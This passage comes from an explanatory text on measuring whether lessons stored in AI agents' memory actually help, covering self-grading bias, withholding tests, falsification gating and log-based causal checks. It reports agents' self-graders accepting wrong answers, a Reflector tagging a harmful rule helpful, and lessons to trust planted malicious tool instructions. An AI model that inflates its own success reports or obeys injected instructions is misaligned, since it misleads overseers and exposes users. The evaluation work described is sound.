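Suppose the agent follows an entry 20% of the time when its score is 0 and 60% of the time when its score is 1. The higher score then triples the influence of each retrieved wrong answer, and combined with the effect on retrieval, the increase is about twentyfold. The threefold increase remains even if the system shows scores to the agent but doesn't use them for retrieval.

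Asadolahi and colleagues looked for the trust effect on BIRD, where their agent retrieved past queries by similarity alone and saw each one's score. It got 32% of questions wrong when none of the retrieved queries was a mistake marked as correct, and 61% when all were. The pattern held within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels. However, retrieved queries resemble the new question, so a model that can't handle a certain kind of question will tend to have written wrong queries in the past and to write another one now. Comparing questions within three broad difficulty levels doesn't rule out this explanation.

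They also argue that the errors compound. Their model of the feedback loop predicts that 45% of the entries marked correct will actually be wrong, close to the 42% they observed and far above the 28% they calculate without feedback. But the 28% is based on the agent's 32% error rate when its retrieved queries were clean. An agent without memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. With the same grader, its accepted answers would contain

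$$\frac{0.476 \times 0.76}{0.476 \times 0.76 + 0.524 \times 0.90} \approx 43\%$$

errors. An agent that never read its memory would thus have filled it with about as many accepted mistakes, so the match with the prediction isn't evidence of compounding.

### Why a stronger judge may not help

How much it helps to have a better model regrade the stored runs depends on that model's accuracy and on how much its mistakes overlap with the self-grader's. Suppose the self-grader accepts 41 of 100 wrong answers, and the second judge also accepts 41% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, the second judge will reject about 24 of the 41 and leave 17. If both accept exactly the same wrong answers, all 41 will remain.

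A second judge is useful only if it tracks the truth and its errors have little correlation with the self-grader's, a requirement Asadolahi and colleagues call the Error-Independence Assumption. They tested several judges on 300 stored answers by Claude Haiku 4.5, lowering the scores of answers that each judge considered wrong. Before any correction, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

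| Second judge | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the self-grader's | Stored scores' correlation with the truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, sampled again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

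The largest GPT-5.4 model's judgments correlated better with the truth than the smallest's, but its errors also overlapped more with the self-grader's. Combining the three judges didn't remove the mistakes they shared. Only the check that looked up outside evidence met the requirements for both correlation with the truth and error overlap.

The questions may have made model judges look unusually weak. Of the 144 answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had marked correct, only 15 were correct, so the questions mostly covered facts the models didn't know. A judge with a test report and a complete log would have more evidence to use. The proof by Asadolahi and colleagues is also narrower than their general conclusion. It rules out any improvement only when the second judge's error rises at least one for one with the self-grader's. The tested correlations were about 0.3 or lower, and the largest model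 did improve the scores slightly. The results are still a good reason to look for a different kind of evidence before trying a larger judge.

In the export example, a stronger model that reads the same log still can't detect the backup. A short program that compares the number of exported records with the number in the database would at least show whether the export was complete.

### Correcting the scores on BIRD

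Asadolahi and colleagues tested this approach on BIRD's 1,534 development questions. Their method, LUCID, marks a stored query as doubtful in any of these cases:

- it crashes, times out or gives different results when run twice;
- it returns nothing for a question that expects an answer;
- it filters on a name or similar value that doesn't appear in the question, which may mean the agent copied the value from an old example.

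These checks don't need a model or a correct answer. They miss many mistakes, but about 90% of the 649 queries they marked were wrong, compared with 46% of all stored queries. LUCID then lowers the scores of the marked queries so the agent no longer sees them as successful examples.

The agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with LUCID. The last two figures are averages over two orders of the questions. LUCID beat self-grading by 1.9 points in one order and 3.9 in the other. Because the self-graded and LUCID agents differed only in the stored scores, this is good evidence that correcting the scores helped. Self-graded memory was still slightly better than none, so the inflated scores seem to have reduced its benefit without eliminating it. The comparison did not include an agent that uses the same checks to repair its query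 before submitting it, which might gain as much or more.

### Rules for a sound counter

The first rule is to take outcomes from outside the agent wherever possible. For an export, that could be a record count, and for code, a test the agent didn't write. If only a model can judge the result, a developer can have people check a sample of its verdicts to estimate what share of good runs and what share of bad runs it accepts. But if those two rates are as close as 76% and 90%, correcting the tally for the model's mistakes magnifies its random error about sevenfold.

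The second rule is to record separately whether the agent received a lesson and whether it used that lesson. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, with three memory systems. A model judge compared each stored entry an agent received with what the agent could already see, then followed the agent's later actions. The comparison matters because an agent may have planned an action before it read advice to take it.

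Most entries were irrelevant, and agents left between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. A counter that credits every retrieved lesson would therefore mostly record runs that the lesson didn't affect. Even when an agent used an entry, the outcome was a poor guide to whether the entry helped. Of the runs in which an entry helped, 23.2% still failed, and 5 of the 16 in which one did harm succeeded. These verdicts came from a model and could be wrong, though it had to cite steps in the log and had the reference solution.

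Two tallies are useful for each lesson, one covering the runs in which the agent followed it and one covering every run in which the agent received it. The first makes the lesson look too good if the agent follows it mainly on easy tasks. The second avoids that bias but includes many runs the lesson didn't affect.

The third rule is to keep a baseline. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) compares runs with and without a memory on 120 tasks in each of five fields. It counts the tasks that failed without the memory and succeeded with it, then subtracts those that succeeded without it and failed with it. ReasoningBank had a net gain of between four and five successes in four fields and a net loss of five in formal verification, which involves proving that a system meets its specification. Differences that small over 120 tasks could be due to chance.

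The paper's own method produced a net gain of 6 to 31 tasks per field. In formal verification, it turned 17 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures, and a count of successes alone would not have shown the 11 new failures. These figures measure the effect of a whole memory, so measuring the effect of a single lesson would require runs that differ only in that lesson.

The last rule is to link each tally to the runs it counts. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a memory without counters in which each lesson includes a short account of its evidence, a reference to its source run and the confidence of the model that wrote it. A tally could store the same kind of reference for each success and failure. If a grader later turns out to be faulty, like the one that rejected "$0.00" because it expected "0", the developer can find the affected runs and correct the count.

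The links also let someone regroup the runs by a condition that nobody considered at first. For the export lesson, the 88 successes and 16 failures would split into 12 successes and 12 failures during the backup, and 76 successes and 4 failures at other hours.

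## Testing a lesson by withholding it

A counter records how often runs succeed with a lesson, but not how often they would have succeeded without it. A *withholding test* estimates the second rate by hiding the lesson from the agent in randomly chosen runs. The system then compares the results of those runs with the results of runs where the agent had the lesson.

### A coin toss before each run

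Suppose the invoice agent has stored "use tool B" after a chance failure of tool A. Before each nightly run, a program tosses a coin. On heads the agent reads the lesson, and on tails the program leaves it out and changes nothing else. After 100 nights, the agent has succeeded in 30 of 50 runs with the lesson and in 45 of 50 without it, because it then goes back to tool A. The estimated effect is the difference between the two success rates:

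$$\hat{\Delta} = \bar{y}_{\text{shown}} - \bar{y}_{\text{hidden}} = 0.60 - 0.90 = -0.30$$

Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{50}} \approx 0.08$$

so the 95% range runs from about −0.46 to −0.14. The lesson does harm, which its counter could not reveal.

The coin matters because its result doesn't depend on the hour, the difficulty of the task or anything else. Even a condition nobody has thought of, such as the export server's backup, will be about equally common in runs with the lesson and runs without it. If a model decided when to hide the lesson, it might hide it mostly on easy tasks, and the comparison would be as misleading as a counter.

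The memory also has to stay fixed during the test. A run with the lesson "always use small pages" might add a new lesson, "use 10". If later runs read the new lesson while the original is withheld, the original still influences those runs.

Small effects take many runs to detect. If exports succeed 84% of the time, estimating a lesson's effect to plus or minus 3 percentage points would take about 1,150 runs with the lesson and 1,150 without it.

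### Duplicates and partners

Withholding one lesson at a time gives misleading results when two lessons have the same effect. Suppose the export agent has stored both "retry once after a failure" and "if a request times out, send it again". During the backup, it succeeds 50% of the time with neither lesson and 75% with either one or both. Removing either lesson alone doesn't change the success rate, so a developer who deleted every lesson with no measured effect would delete both and lower the success rate by 25 percentage points.

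Tossing a separate coin for each lesson avoids this. In half of the runs the second lesson is absent, and the first then adds 25 points. In the other half it adds nothing. The average effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 - 0.50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 - 0.75) = 0.125$$

for each lesson. Neither looks useless any more, though each gets only half of the credit.

Lessons that help only as a pair get the same score. Suppose one lesson is to save the agent's position and the other is to resume from it. Each might add 25 points, but only when the other is present. The average is again 12.5 points, but here the developer has to keep both. The developer can tell the two cases apart by comparing all four combinations, but ten lessons have 1,024 combinations, too many to test one by one.

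### The same procedure, helpful and harmful playbooks

In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) randomly withheld lessons that agents had written themselves. They first measured whether whole playbooks helped. Most of the work concerns ACE, which adds lessons to a playbook and tags them as helpful or harmful. They ran ACE with three open models on AppWorld, WebShop and ALFWorld. Each model had two AppWorld settings, one in which the Reflector received only whether the task had passed and one in which it received the result of each test. They excluded the smallest model on ALFWorld because it solved almost no tasks there, which left eleven settings.

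In each setting, they built three playbooks from the same training tasks in different orders. The table shows success on new tasks when the agent read a whole playbook.

| Model and benchmark | No playbook | Playbook 1 | Playbook 2 | Playbook 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, pass/fail | 78.4 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, each test | 78.4 | 82.5 | 58.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 27B, WebShop | 44.4 | 59.0 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
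| Qwen 27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen 9B, AppWorld, pass/fail | 19.8 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 9B, AppWorld, each test | 19.8 | 40.3 | 17.3 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 9B, WebShop | 43.8 | 24.3 | 34.5 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 31B, AppWorld, pass/fail | 70.6 | 15.9 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 31B, AppWorld, each test | 69.9 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| Gemma 31B, WebShop | 47.7 | 57.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Gemma 31B, ALFWorld | 50.6 | 84.3 | 88.8 | 79.9 |

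Scoring the same playbook twice changed its result by at most 5 points, so Pham and colleagues call a playbook harmful if the agent scores more than 5 points lower with it than with no playbook. Of the first playbooks in the eleven settings, five helped, two made little difference and four did harm. By the same rule, 14 of all 33 playbooks were harmful, three of them only just. In three settings, one playbook did harm while another from the same procedure did not. For the two Qwen models, the runs that produced these playbooks differed only in the order of the tasks and random variation in the agent's actions.

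### Helpful tags on a harmful rule

The worst results came from Qwen 27B on AppWorld with pass/fail feedback. One of its rules was to always give a concrete, non-empty answer when closing a task. Many AppWorld tasks should be closed without an answer, and they fail if the agent gives one. The agent answered 69.0% of those tasks with this rule and others like it in its input, and 37.5% without them.

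The Reflector had tagged that rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Every task ends with the same closing call, so the agent followed the rule in every run. The Reflector was never shown the checker, only a sensible instruction that the agent had obeyed. Pham and colleagues describe such rules as written for an imagined validator. When the Reflector was shown which tests had failed, it wrote no such rules.

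Pruning by tags therefore did little good. The first playbook was harmful in four settings, and in three of them it remained harmful after Pham and colleagues kept only the best-tagged lessons, which made up at most 40% of its text. Across 81 groups of lessons, the rank correlation between helpful tags and measured effects was 0.21. The tags were sometimes right, as on WebShop, where the most harmful group of lessons from the smaller Qwen model had 586 harmful tags and 133 helpful ones.

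### Withholding lessons in blocks

A single lesson rarely changes the success rate enough to measure, so Pham and colleagues withhold groups of related lessons. Their method, Randomized Block Curation (RBC), works as follows:

1. It sorts the lessons in a playbook into eight blocks by similarity of wording.
2. On each practice run, it tosses a coin for every block and shows the agent only the blocks that come up heads.
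3. It estimates each block's effect, with a separate baseline for each task so that hard tasks don't count against the blocks that happened to be present.
4. It keeps the blocks with a positive estimate, best first, up to 40% of the playbook's length.
5. It does this for all three playbooks, then tries the three shortened playbooks, the three whole ones and no playbook on fresh practice runs, and uses whichever scores best.

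Let $V(T)$ be the success rate when the agent reads the set of blocks $T$. The effect of block $j$ is its gain averaged over all combinations of the other blocks:

$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}_T\left[V(T \cup \{j\}) - V(T)\right]$$

A plain difference in means estimates this without assuming that the blocks act independently. About half of the runs with block $j$ also contain any other block, and so do about half of the runs without it, so the other block's influence cancels out on average. With $n$ runs split evenly and a variance of $\sigma^2$ in the results, the estimate has variance

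$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}$$

The same runs serve all eight blocks. Leaving out one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many for the same precision.

On AppWorld, the test used 684 practice runs per playbook. For a pass/fail result, $\sigma^2$ is at most 0.25, so the 95% range is at most about 7.5 points either way. The test can therefore detect the harm from the block with the answer rules, which lowered success by about 32 points, but it can't distinguish a slightly useful block from a useless one.

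Most duplicates also fall into the same block because their wording is similar, so the test measures them together. Redundancy between blocks remains a problem. For Gemma on ALFWorld, keeping every block with a positive estimate scored 75.9, compared with 83.1 under the 40% limit, because the small gains measured for each block separately did not sum when the blocks were combined.

Pham and colleagues repeated the whole comparison in eight more settings using Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that rewrites its entire playbook after each batch of tasks.

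| What the agent reads | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | All 19 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Whole playbook | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Lessons chosen by the system's own tags or counts | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| Blocks chosen by withholding, one playbook | 61.9 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| One whole playbook or none, whichever did better in practice | 62.2 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
| Best of three whole playbooks or none | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
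| Full RBC | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

Measuring a playbook's effect clearly worked better than relying on the agent's own judgment, but most of the improvement came from simply testing whole playbooks. Comparing one whole playbook with none did about as well as testing its blocks, and choosing among three whole playbooks came within half a point of full RBC.

Testing blocks was more useful once playbooks had grown long. After up to ten passes through the training tasks, RBC scored an average of 3.1 points higher across nine ACE settings than the alternative of using either the best whole playbook or none. With Qwen 27B on AppWorld and full test results, RBC scored 84.9, while the alternative used no playbook and scored 78.4.

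The tests used medium-sized open models that answered without extended reasoning. Pham and colleagues repeated one case where the playbook had hurt performance, Qwen 9B on WebShop, with reasoning switched on. The whole playbook still lowered the score from 46.3 to 26.4.

### Lessons that the search never finds

The playbook tests control exactly what the agent reads. Many memory systems search a large store and show the agent only a few entries, which makes withholding tests harder to interpret. If the search never returns the retry lesson, removing it from the store makes no measured difference, just as if the lesson were useless.

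Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express this as a product. For a given task, the effect of storing memory $m$ is

$$U(m) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times U_R(m)$$

where $U_R(m)$ is its effect once it is in the agent's input. If a memory is never retrieved, $U(m)$ is zero whatever the value of $U_R(m)$, and no amount of shuffling the store will reveal the difference. The test has to randomise what the search delivers.

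Their method therefore reserves a few of the places in the model's input for memories drawn from a chosen pool, and leaves the rest to the ordinary search. Each memory in the pool gets almost the same number of turns. In their example, two reserved places over 90 runs provide 180 turns, so each of 32 memories gets five or six. Independent random draws would leave about a third of the pool with fewer than five. The estimator is again a difference in means:

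$$\hat{U}_R(m) = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{\text{exposed}} Y_t - \frac{1}{T-n_m}\sum_{\text{not exposed}} Y_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the result of run $t$, $T$ is the number of runs and $n_m$ is the number of turns that memory $m$ received. With only six turns and a pass/fail result at even odds, the 95% range would be about 41 percentage points either way, so such estimates are better for ranking many memories than for judging one.

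Behnam and Wang tested this on memories of conversations, where the benchmark specifies which memories a question requires. The search never returned 61 of the 113 required memories (54%) on the LongMemEval benchmark, or 67% of those on another benchmark, LoCoMo. Retrieving more entries doesn't solve the problem, because in Mem0, a memory system in use, recovering half of the missing memories would have meant putting 138 entries in the input, out of an average of 291.

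They then compared randomising the store with randomising retrieval. A required memory received a higher estimate than an unneeded one 54% of the time with a randomised store, barely better than guessing, and 66% of the time with randomised retrieval. The two methods did equally well on memories that the ordinary search returned, so the improvement came from memories that search had missed.

The result is limited because Behnam and Wang made sure that the pool contained the memories relevant to the test questions, while three practical rules for choosing a pool found almost none of them. The memories were also facts from conversations, not advice that an agent acts on.

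Even good estimates of a memory's effect were not enough to decide which memories to keep. On LoCoMo, estimates made separately for each question ranked a required memory above an unneeded one 78% of the time, but averages over all questions did so only 58% of the time. No way of combining the estimates into one score predicted well how much a memory would help with new questions. Lessons may have the same problem, because the same lesson can be valuable during backups and irrelevant at other hours.

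### Testing a lesson before storing it

These tests evaluate lessons that are already in memory. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) test each lesson before it enters memory, using Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE). A model must write the lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: the condition under which it applies, the change in behaviour, the expected effect, and a verifier that can check the result. In one example, the condition is that a user asks for a round-trip flight and gives both dates. The agent then selects round-trip mode and fills in both dates before searching. The expected effect is a booking with two valid flights, and the verifier checks the booking database.

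The system then compares the agent with and without the lesson on three sets of tasks:

- Eight *target* tasks, where the lesson should help.
- Sixteen *falsification* tasks, chosen to make the lesson fail. Some are close to the limit of its condition, and others look similar but call for different behaviour.
- Sixteen *regression* tasks that the agent can already solve.

The system stores the lesson if success on the target tasks rises by at least 3 points, no more than 5% of the falsification tasks fail, and the average loss on the regression tasks is at most 1 point. A falsification task fails if the score drops or the expected effect doesn't appear. If the lesson helps but its failures share a feature that a narrower condition could exclude, the system rewrites the condition once and tests again. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.

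In one example of the rewriting step, the original lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request contained the word "reschedule". It raised success on the target tasks by 10.4 points but failed 3 of the 16 falsification tasks, including requests to create a second event. The rewritten lesson applied only when exactly one event matched and the user wanted a new time for it. It raised success by 7.6 points and failed none of the 16 tasks. The system rejected another lesson, to trust urgent messages from tools, because the lesson failed 5 of 16 tasks, some of which contained planted malicious instructions.

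If the system had tested lessons only on target tasks, it would have let many bad ones through. In one analysis of 380 candidate lessons, it stored 104. It rejected another 101 that had passed the 3-point threshold for helping but failed an average of 23% of their falsification tasks.

Tang and colleagues call a stored lesson harmful if it lowers performance on separate tasks that played no part in the test. The following rates are for DeepSeek V3.1:

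| System | Harmful share of stored lessons |
|---|---|
| FGSE | 3.6% |
| ACE, two versions | 7.9% and 8.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 10.9% |
| FGSE with a model as judge instead of executable checks | 9.4% |
| FGSE without falsification tasks | 10.6% |
| FGSE with free-form lessons | 11.3% |

With GPT-4o mini, the harmful-update rate was 4.5% for FGSE and 8.7% for A-Mem, a system that links and updates its notes. The comparisons between versions of FGSE are the most informative because they change one part at a time. The comparison with other systems is harder to interpret because the same table lists a rate of 16.9% for a plain tool-calling agent, which normally stores no lessons, with no explanation of what its updates were.

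The test sets are also small. One failure in 16 tasks is 6.25%, so the 5% limit allows no failures. But a lesson with a true failure rate of 17% would pass all 16 tasks about one time in 20. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 tasks without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter rule with margins for error, but their main experiments use thresholds without those margins.

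Random failures can make a useless lesson look helpful or a harmless one look harmful. Suppose the system tests "always use small pages" on eight exports during the backup, once with the lesson and once without. One additional success is a gain of 12.5 percentage points, and a useless lesson would produce at least one about 40% of the time. If 5% of exports fail at other hours for unrelated reasons, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 tasks run with a harmless lesson would fail, and the system would reject the lesson. Tang and colleagues reduce this noise by repeating runs and, where possible, using the same random settings with and without the lesson.

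### When the average hides harm

A lesson can raise the average success rate and still make some tasks fail. In formal verification, the memory in *COUNTERMEM* caused 11 of 120 tasks to fail and 17 others to succeed, a net gain of 5 percentage points. Over all 600 pairs of runs in five fields, it produced a net gain of 94 successes, compared with 13 for ReasoningBank.

Memory isn't necessarily the cause of a broken task, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time under the same conditions. If it had a 90% chance of success on each of 120 tasks, two identical sets of runs would show about 11 broken tasks and 11 rescued ones. Running the agent twice without memory would show how many such reversals to expect by chance.

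A second experiment in *COUNTERMEM* gives clearer evidence of hidden harm. Each stored correction has a condition for its use. For example, a database query for people aged "at least 18" should use ≥ instead of >, but a query for people "over 18" should keep >. When the experimenters removed the conditions, the share of uses that did harm rose from 4.2% to 6.1% on ordinary tasks. On tasks that looked like the original but did not meet the condition, it rose from 11.8% to 34.2%. A withholding test on ordinary tasks alone would have missed most of this damage, which is a strong reason to include tasks like those in Tang and colleagues' falsification set.

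### Cost, rare tasks and safety rules

Testing can take more runs than learning. On AppWorld, building three playbooks took 1,350 runs, and full RBC brought the total to about 4,600. Choosing among whole playbooks instead brought it to about 2,030. RBC's shorter playbooks saved tokens on later tasks, but at the average figures Pham and colleagues report for ACE, those savings would offset the extra testing only after roughly 12,400 tasks. FGSE needs up to 80 runs per candidate lesson, 40 with it and 40 without, and considers up to three candidates after each task.

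Lessons for rare tasks, such as closing the annual accounts, may never get enough runs to test. Even a monthly task gives only six runs with the lesson and six without it in a year. If success is close to even odds, the 95% range for the difference in success rates would extend more than 50 percentage points either way. A developer can test such a lesson on a copy of the system or group it with similar lessons, but results from easier substitutes may not carry over. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, the AppWorld practice tasks came from a different set than the final ones, which largely explained why RBC still scored lower than using no playbook in two settings.

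All of these methods depend on a reliable outcome signal. Random withholding makes the two groups of runs comparable, but it doesn't correct a bad grader. With the self-grader that accepted 76% of wrong database queries and 90% of correct ones, a true gain of 20 points would appear as 2.8 points. When Pham and colleagues replaced the real AppWorld results with a model's judgment, the blocks they selected failed in two settings, whichever judging prompt they used.

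Some lessons are too dangerous to withhold. If the invoice agent has learned to confirm a new bank account before paying, a withholding test on live payments would remove that protection half of the time. Confirmation doesn't help the agent complete more payments, and it may lower the success rate when nobody replies, so a method that keeps only lessons with a positive effect could delete the rule. Even if 100 runs without the rule produced no fraudulent payment, the true fraud rate could still be as high as 3%. Such rules should always stay in the live agent's input. A developer who wants to test one should do so in a simulation and count harm separately from success.

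The risks are milder with ordinary lessons, but Behnam and Wang point out that random exposure can still make individual answers worse in a deployed system, because a random memory replaces one that the search had ranked highly.

### Helpful advice with a false cause

Suppose the export agent's lesson is "large pages cause time-outs, so use small pages and resend any page that fails". Resending helps during the backup, but page size makes no difference. A withholding test would show that the lesson raises the success rate, even though its stated cause is false. Splitting the lesson into its two pieces of advice and randomly withholding each one independently would show that only resending helps.

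However, the test, like a counter, cannot check any reason a lesson gives for resending. FGSE's four-part format has the same limit, because a lesson can correctly predict an effect without explaining it.

A measured gain may not come from the lesson's advice. Any added text could make an agent more careful or distract it, so a fairer comparison replaces the lesson with an irrelevant note of similar length, as Nakayashiki did, instead of just removing it. A lesson may also state a true cause and have no measured effect. If the agent already retries every failed request, a lesson that correctly names the backup as the cause and recommends retrying would change nothing.

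## Checking a stated cause against the log

A withholding test can show whether "use small pages" helps the export agent, but not whether large pages cause time-outs. To check the stated cause, someone has to return to the logs, and sometimes to the server. The following procedure puts the cheapest checks first, so that many false lessons fail before anyone reruns a task:

1. Split the lesson into its event, cause, scope and recommendation.
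2. Have a program find the event in the log.
3. Require the writer to cite the log steps that support the cause, and confirm that those steps exist.
4. Search all stored runs for counterexamples, meaning runs that had the factor and succeeded or lacked it and failed.
5. Compare outcomes with and without the factor under like conditions.
6. Replay a failed run from a saved state with only that factor changed, and replay it again with nothing changed.
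7. Mark the cause as supported, refuted or undetermined.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that follows a similar order when an agent's input may have caused it to fail. The system first compares failed and successful runs, and uses replay only if the cause is still unclear from the logs. It keeps an attribution only if the evidence distinguishes the failures from the successes.

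### A false lesson with a valid citation

A program can confirm the event in the export lesson by searching the log for a large request followed by a time-out. The search needs no model and catches invented events, such as an error message the server never sent.

Suppose the model that wrote the false lesson cites step 14, where the agent requested 1,000 records, and step 15, where the request timed out. The lesson passes the citation check because both steps exist and match its wording, but they show only that the time-out followed the request. If the server had replied that the page exceeded its size limit, the citation would have supported the stated cause.

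Citations work better when the agent has broken an explicit rule. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, a method in which a model first writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy. The system then evaluates each constraint at each step and gives a judge the step-by-step results. This could catch the agent that tried to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, because the rules forbid that payment. It wouldn't help with the export, because no rule forbids large pages.

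### The same rates in both periods

The export agent had made 104 runs before it stored the lesson, 40 with large pages and 64 with small ones. Of the large-page runs, 29 succeeded, which refutes "always". Five small-page runs failed, so small pages don't guarantee success either. But large pages could still make a time-out more likely, and the totals seem to support that:

$$\frac{11}{40} = 27.5\% \qquad \text{against} \qquad \frac{5}{64} \approx 7.8\%$$

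The gap of about 20 percentage points has a 95% range of roughly 4 to 35, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The gap disappears once the runs are split by time:

| Period | Large pages that failed | Small pages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| During the backup | 10 of 20 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| At other hours | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| All runs | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 5 of 64 (7.8%) |

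Half of the large-page runs took place during the backup, compared with one in sixteen of the small-page runs. That difference in timing accounts for the whole gap:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(50\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5\%) = 27.5\% \qquad\quad \tfrac{1}{16}(50\%) + \tfrac{15}{16}(5\%) \approx 7.8\%$$

Statisticians call a condition like the backup, which affects the outcome and also happens to go with the suspected cause, a confounder.

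Someone who doesn't know about the backup can still find this split, because the log records the time of every run. A program that groups the runs by each recorded field in turn would find that 12 of the 16 failures fell within the same few hours. However, a search through 20 irrelevant fields has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes the usual 5% test for significance, so any field found this way needs confirmation from new runs.

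Equal failure rates remove the evidence against page size, but they don't prove that it has no effect. Only four small-page runs took place during the backup, so the difference in failure rates during that period is uncertain by more than 50 percentage points either way. The 104 runs after the lesson include another 24 small-page exports during the backup, of which 12 failed, and adding them narrows the uncertainty to about 29 points either way. None of the 104 runs used large pages, so the comparison still requires the older logs.

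Researchers can make the same mistake when they count causes only in failed runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined 9,199 runs in which an attack on an agent had succeeded. The malicious content had arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of these runs, but 84.6% of the test cases delivered the attack that way. The first figure alone would make such responses look especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a range from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data showed no clear effect of the delivery route.

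*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes the FAMAS method, which avoids this error by ranking agents on how often they appear in failed and in successful runs. This comparison still requires the runs to have similar conditions. It would rank large pages as suspicious if applied to page sizes in the 104 exports.

### Replaying the failed export

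Suppose an engineer restores the failed export at noon and requests a small page. The request succeeds, as 95% of requests do at that hour, and the lesson seems to be confirmed. But the original large page would have succeeded just as often. The engineer therefore needs to replay the run both ways and subtract:

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j(\text{small page}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j(\text{large page})$$

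Here $Y_j$ is 1 if replay $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $k$ is the number of replays of each kind. The expected result at noon is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) calls the unchanged replay a placebo because it measures how often the agent would succeed on a second try anyway.

Without a placebo, random failures can make harmless factors look like causes. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a model proposes several replacements for a step, and the system reruns everything after that step with each one. The step counts as responsible if at least one replacement turns the failure into a success. Suppose someone applied this rule to the export during the backup, where each rerun has a 50% chance of success. With three replacements that don't change that chance, the step would still count as responsible with probability $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$.

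The unchanged replay also tests whether the saved state is complete. Half of the large-page requests failed at night, but only 5% fail in the replay at noon. This mismatch means that something outside the saved state affected the original run.

A saved state can be incomplete even when every copy restored from it behaves the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored five copies of each. The five copies of each state had identical digital fingerprints and behaved identically. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Restoring that position as well removed every difference.

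The scripted agent retried its failed calls, so the final results were the same with or without the fix, and comparing outcomes would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history to rerun the agent from a saved state with that history changed. They also want a report of how closely an unchanged replay matches the original run, a figure they found for none of the replay methods they reviewed. Canale and Soulis do check that their environment reproduces every recorded observation exactly before they change an action.

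For the export, a fair replay needs a copy of the server with the backup running. Suppose engineers request 200 large pages and 200 small ones from that copy, and 101 of the large and 98 of the small requests fail. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, give or take about 10, so page size can't explain a gap of 20 points, and the engineers can mark it as refuted. The backup is still undetermined as a cause, because other jobs may run at the same hour. If an administrator moves the backup to three in the morning and the failures move with it, the engineers can mark the backup as supported.

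### How well do models find the cause?

A model could propose causes for this procedure to check. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for measuring how well models locate the causes of failures. It contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines a decisive error as an action whose correction would turn the failure into a success, assuming that the later steps adapt correctly. If a run has several such errors, the paper uses the earliest.

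GPT-4o identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, but it identified the step that caused the failure less often than random guessing did. When it read the log one step at a time, it found the right step 14.2% of the time. The three people who labelled the failures were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

Recent models do much better. In tests by Zheng and colleagues on the same benchmark, the best models found the step in 52% of short logs and 39% of long ones. The 39% figure is consistent with correct answers on 11 of 28 logs, so one more correct answer would raise it by almost four points.

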